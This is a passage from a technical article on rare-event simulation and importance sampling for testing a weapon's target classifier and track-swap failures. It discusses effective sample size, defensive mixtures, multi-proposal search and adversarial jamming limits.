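Fixing one of these faults doesn't fix the others. A disturbance of 9 might represent a physically possible approach through extraordinary interference, so an expert would accept it despite its tiny nominal probability. The lidar attack that deleted 112 points from one vehicle produced this kind of failure. A probability term would rank such failures last, but it wouldn't remove invalid inputs if the nominal distribution gave them too much probability.

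Failures that are likely but don't affect the surrogate are the hardest to notice, because the search returns nothing suspicious. The search misses classifier errors in this way when the loss is misleading, and it can miss a track swap because the swap occurs outside the classifier.

### A second route to the same engagement

Extending the running example shows the size of the error. So far, a friendly aircraft gets the label "missile" only when the disturbance x exceeds 4, which happens on 3.2 flights in 100,000. Now suppose the aircraft also passes close to a real missile. A second disturbance, y, summarizes everything that could confuse the tracking software. It is independent of x and also follows a standard normal distribution. When y exceeds 3.5, the tracker swaps the two tracks after the classifier has labelled both correctly, and the aircraft gets the label "missile".

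The probability of a swap is about 2.3 in 10,000, so swaps are seven times as common as classifier errors. The weapon engages the aircraft in either case, and the total failure probability is about 2.6 in 10,000.

A tester who knows only about the classifier would use the proposal from the first section, which centres x on 4 and needs 450 runs. It leaves y at its nominal distribution, so the chance that none of the 450 runs contains a swap is

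(1 − 0.000233)⁴⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90

In those nine campaigns out of ten, the tester reports a failure probability of about 3.2 in 100,000, about an eighth of the true value.

Even when a campaign contains a swap, the estimate usually remains too low. The importance weight depends only on x and equals exp(8 − 4x). In this campaign, a run without a classifier error typically has x around 3.2, so its weight is 0.008. If such a run contains a swap, it adds 0.008/450 to the estimate and raises it to about 5 in 100,000, still a fifth of the true value.

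The weight is so small because real swaps mostly happen on ordinary flights, where x is near 0. About 98% of flights have x below 2, but the proposal draws such values in only 2.3% of its runs. A swap with x below 2 occurs about once in 190,000 runs, compared with once in 4,400 runs of random testing. Aiming at the classifier error therefore makes the swap over 40 times harder to measure. The estimate is still unbiased, because one of those rare runs would have an enormous weight that offsets the campaigns without any.

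### Effective sample size

Testers often check an importance-sampling estimate by its effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. If w̄ₖ is the weight of run k divided by the sum of all the weights, then

effective sample size = 1 / (w̄₁² + w̄₂² + … )

Four runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one run carries 97% of the weight and the others 1% each, the effective sample size falls to about 1.06, and the result depends almost entirely on that one run. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, Helal and Elvira (2025) calculate the effective sample size in every round and adjust the weights when it falls below half the number of samples, though they acknowledge that the measure has drawbacks.

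In the example, about 225 of the 450 runs end in a classifier error, and the effective sample size of these failures is about 80, which corresponds to the 10% relative error the tester planned for. But the formula uses only the weights of runs the tester has drawn, so a failure that appears in none of them doesn't affect the result. The effective sample size is about 80 whether or not the tracker can swap tracks.

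If the tester also included the runs that ended correctly, the effective sample size would be only a few runs out of 450, because the correct runs with the lowest x have by far the largest weights. Any proposal centred so far from ordinary flights would produce a similarly low value, even one that covered every failure, so the low value would not be evidence of missed failures.

Agreement between repeated campaigns is no better a check, as the language-model experiments showed. Helal and Elvira tested several methods on a problem that fails when the sum of many standard normal disturbances, divided by the square root of their number, exceeds 3.5. The true probability is again 2.3 in 10,000. With 80 disturbances, a method that combines subset simulation with a single proposal gave an estimate of 5.6 × 10⁻¹², about 40 million times too low. The reported spread of its estimates was only about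 50% of that estimate. The problem has a single failure region, so a method can miss most of the failure probability even when there is no second region to find.

Arief, Huang and colleagues warn in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) that importance sampling on a black-box system can underestimate the failure probability without any diagnostic detecting the error. They propose training a neural network to learn which disturbances cause failure, then estimating bounds on the probability. A follow-up, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), applies the approach to driving algorithms. An upper bound, even one that is much too high, is a safer basis for releasing a weapon than a single estimate that may have missed a failure region.

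### What a share of nominal runs adds

Random testing does not use a surrogate, so it can find failures of any kind that the simulator can produce. A defensive mixture, which draws part of its runs from the nominal distribution, keeps some of this ability. If the tester adds 450 nominal runs to the 450 aimed at the classifier, the chance that the campaign contains a swap rises only from 10% to 19%.

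The estimate is hardly more reliable. A swap on an ordinary flight now has a weight of about 2, so one such swap adds 2/900 to the estimate and brings it to about 23 in 10,000, more than eight times too high. With a small nominal share, the estimate is therefore most often eight times too low and occasionally eight times too high. But the tester would at least have a recording of a swap to investigate, which is more useful than the estimate.

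Larger nominal samples also set a limit on what the campaign has missed. If N nominal runs contain no failure of an unfamiliar kind, the tester can say with 95% confidence that such failures occur in fewer than about 3/N of all runs:

| Nominal runs without an unfamiliar failure | Time at one minute per run | Upper limit on everything missed |
|---|---|---|
| 450 | 7.5 hours | 1 in 150 |
| 13,000 | 9 days | 1 in 4,300 |
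| 95,000 | 66 days | 1 in 32,000 |

Thirteen thousand runs would have a 95% chance of including at least one swap. The last row gives the number of runs needed to establish that the missed failures, taken together, are no more common than the classifier errors. That is far fewer runs than random testing needs to measure the classifier's error rate, but over 200 times the 450 runs the tester had planned.

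Once the tester knows about the swap, they can estimate its probability to within 10% in about 400 runs by centring y on 3.5 and leaving x at its nominal distribution. However, this requires a graded measure of how close the tracker is to a swap, which the classifier's margin doesn't provide.

### Searching several failure regions at once

Helal and Elvira designed their method, subset adaptive importance sampling, for systems that can fail in several separate ways. It moves several proposal distributions towards failure together:

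1. Each proposal draws its own samples, and the system's score shows how close each sample came to failure.
2. Each proposal contributes its own best samples, typically the top tenth, to the choice of the next threshold. This prevents one successful proposal from setting the threshold alone.
3. The method assigns each sample to the proposal most likely to have produced it, then moves each proposal towards its samples.
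4. The steps repeat until the threshold reaches failure. The final estimate combines all rounds and gives the later ones more weight.

One test had two disturbances and four failure regions, with a total failure probability of 6.4 in 100,000. Helal and Elvira compared their method with cross-entropy population Monte Carlo, an earlier method that also uses several proposals. With four proposals each, their method found all four regions and the earlier one found two. These are the typical errors relative to the true probability, with 200 samples per proposal in each round:

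| Number of proposals | Earlier method | Subset adaptive importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 302% | 34% |
| 4 | 453% | 4.5% |
| 6 | 180% | 3.5% |

With fewer proposals than regions, the new method converged on the most likely failures and its error was much larger. A tester who doesn't know the number of regions should therefore start with more proposals than seem necessary.

The extra proposals help only if the score includes every kind of failure. In this test, the score was the smallest of four margins, one for each region. The equivalent for the weapon would be the smaller of 4 − x and 3.5 − y, which could lead a search to both routes. If the score were 4 − x alone, all the proposals would move towards x = 4, however many there were.

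### Omissions that cost little

Covering every failure region may not be necessary. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, studied what happens when a proposal leaves some regions out. The standard advice is to centre one part of the proposal on each dominating point, roughly the most likely failure in its part of the failure region, but a complex system can have a great many. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, finding the first 100 took a week, and there were probably many more.

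Most of that effort was unnecessary. Bai and colleagues estimated how often random noise changed the network's label, using between one and 41 dominating points, and the estimates barely differed. The estimates also matched those from random testing wherever errors were common enough for random testing to work. In another experiment, a total changes in ten random steps, and a failure occurs if it ever exceeds a limit. The estimated failure probability was 9.15 × 10⁻⁸ with one point and 9.23 × 10⁻⁸ with all ten, but the margin of error was twice as wide with ten.

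They explain that theorists judge a proposal by its theoretical variance, which is enormous when a run that strays into a neglected region can have a huge weight. Such a run almost never occurs in a campaign of moderate length, so the estimate is close to the probability of the regions that the proposal covers. This estimate is accurate if the neglected regions contain very little of the total probability.

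Suppose the classifier in the running example also failed when x was below −5. That would add about 3 in 10 million to the failure probability, or 0.9% of the total from classifier errors. A tester who aimed only at x = 4 would miss that 0.9%, which is well within the 10% error of the estimate. Missing the track swap would matter far more, because it accounts for 88% of all failures. Bai and colleagues' theorem for weaker guarantees supports the same conclusion, since it allows the estimate to be wrong by the share of the probability left out.

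The random steps also show that a search can leave out a point and still sample the failures around it. At the least rare setting, 26% of failures lay outside the region of the most likely point. Over 1% of the runs aimed at that point still landed among these failures, so a campaign of 10,000 runs included more than a hundred of them. The 450 runs aimed at the classifier have no such overlap with the swaps.

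Bai and colleagues also use probability to choose what to omit. They keep the most likely point, so anything they leave out is less likely. A search that follows the classifier's margin omits whatever doesn't affect the margin, however likely it is. Bai and colleagues recommend covering every point where feasible and warn of underestimates otherwise.

### Disturbances chosen by an opponent

Ranking failures by their nominal probability assumes that nobody is trying to cause them. An opponent who wanted a battery to shoot down its own side's aircraft could create conditions that almost never arise by chance, and might, for example, use a jammer to produce x = 9. Tests that change individual pixels are therefore useful, and Riccio and Tonella consider them more relevant to security than to ordinary function.

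But the objection doesn't justify treating every failing input as equally serious. An opponent also has limits, and the result depends heavily on what they are. Suppose a jammer can add up to a fixed amount to x in the running example:

| Largest amount added to x | The aircraft gets the wrong label if the natural x exceeds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0013 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.023 |
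| 3 | 1 | 0.16 |

With no limit, the probability is 1, as it would be for any other classifier with a threshold on x. A commander therefore learns very little from the statement that an opponent can fool the classifier without a model of what the opponent can do and how much effort and risk it would take. The model should cover equipment, knowledge of the weapon and the risk of discovery, since a jammer that transmits also reveals its position. The search can then look for the failure that takes the opponent the least effort and risk to cause, instead of the most probable failure. In the reward for adaptive stress testing, for example, a measure of that effort and risk would replace the negative log-probability of each disturbance the opponent chooses, while natural disturbances would keep theirs.

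The model also determines which inputs are valid. No friendly aircraft can dive at 70 degrees and 1,200 metres per second, but a transmitter that sends false radar returns might make one appear to. That track would be invalid in a test of ordinary use but valid in a test against jamming. Conversely, many attacks on image classifiers assume access to every pixel, but an opponent outside the weapon can't edit its data directly.

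The tester should report the 2.3% failure rate under jamming separately from the rate in ordinary use, because a combined probability would depend on how often an opponent chose to jam. If an opponent with a jammer of strength 2 interfered with one flight in a thousand, this would add about 2.3 failures in 100,000 flights to the 3.2 that the classifier produces naturally. But an opponent who learned that the jammer worked would use it more often.
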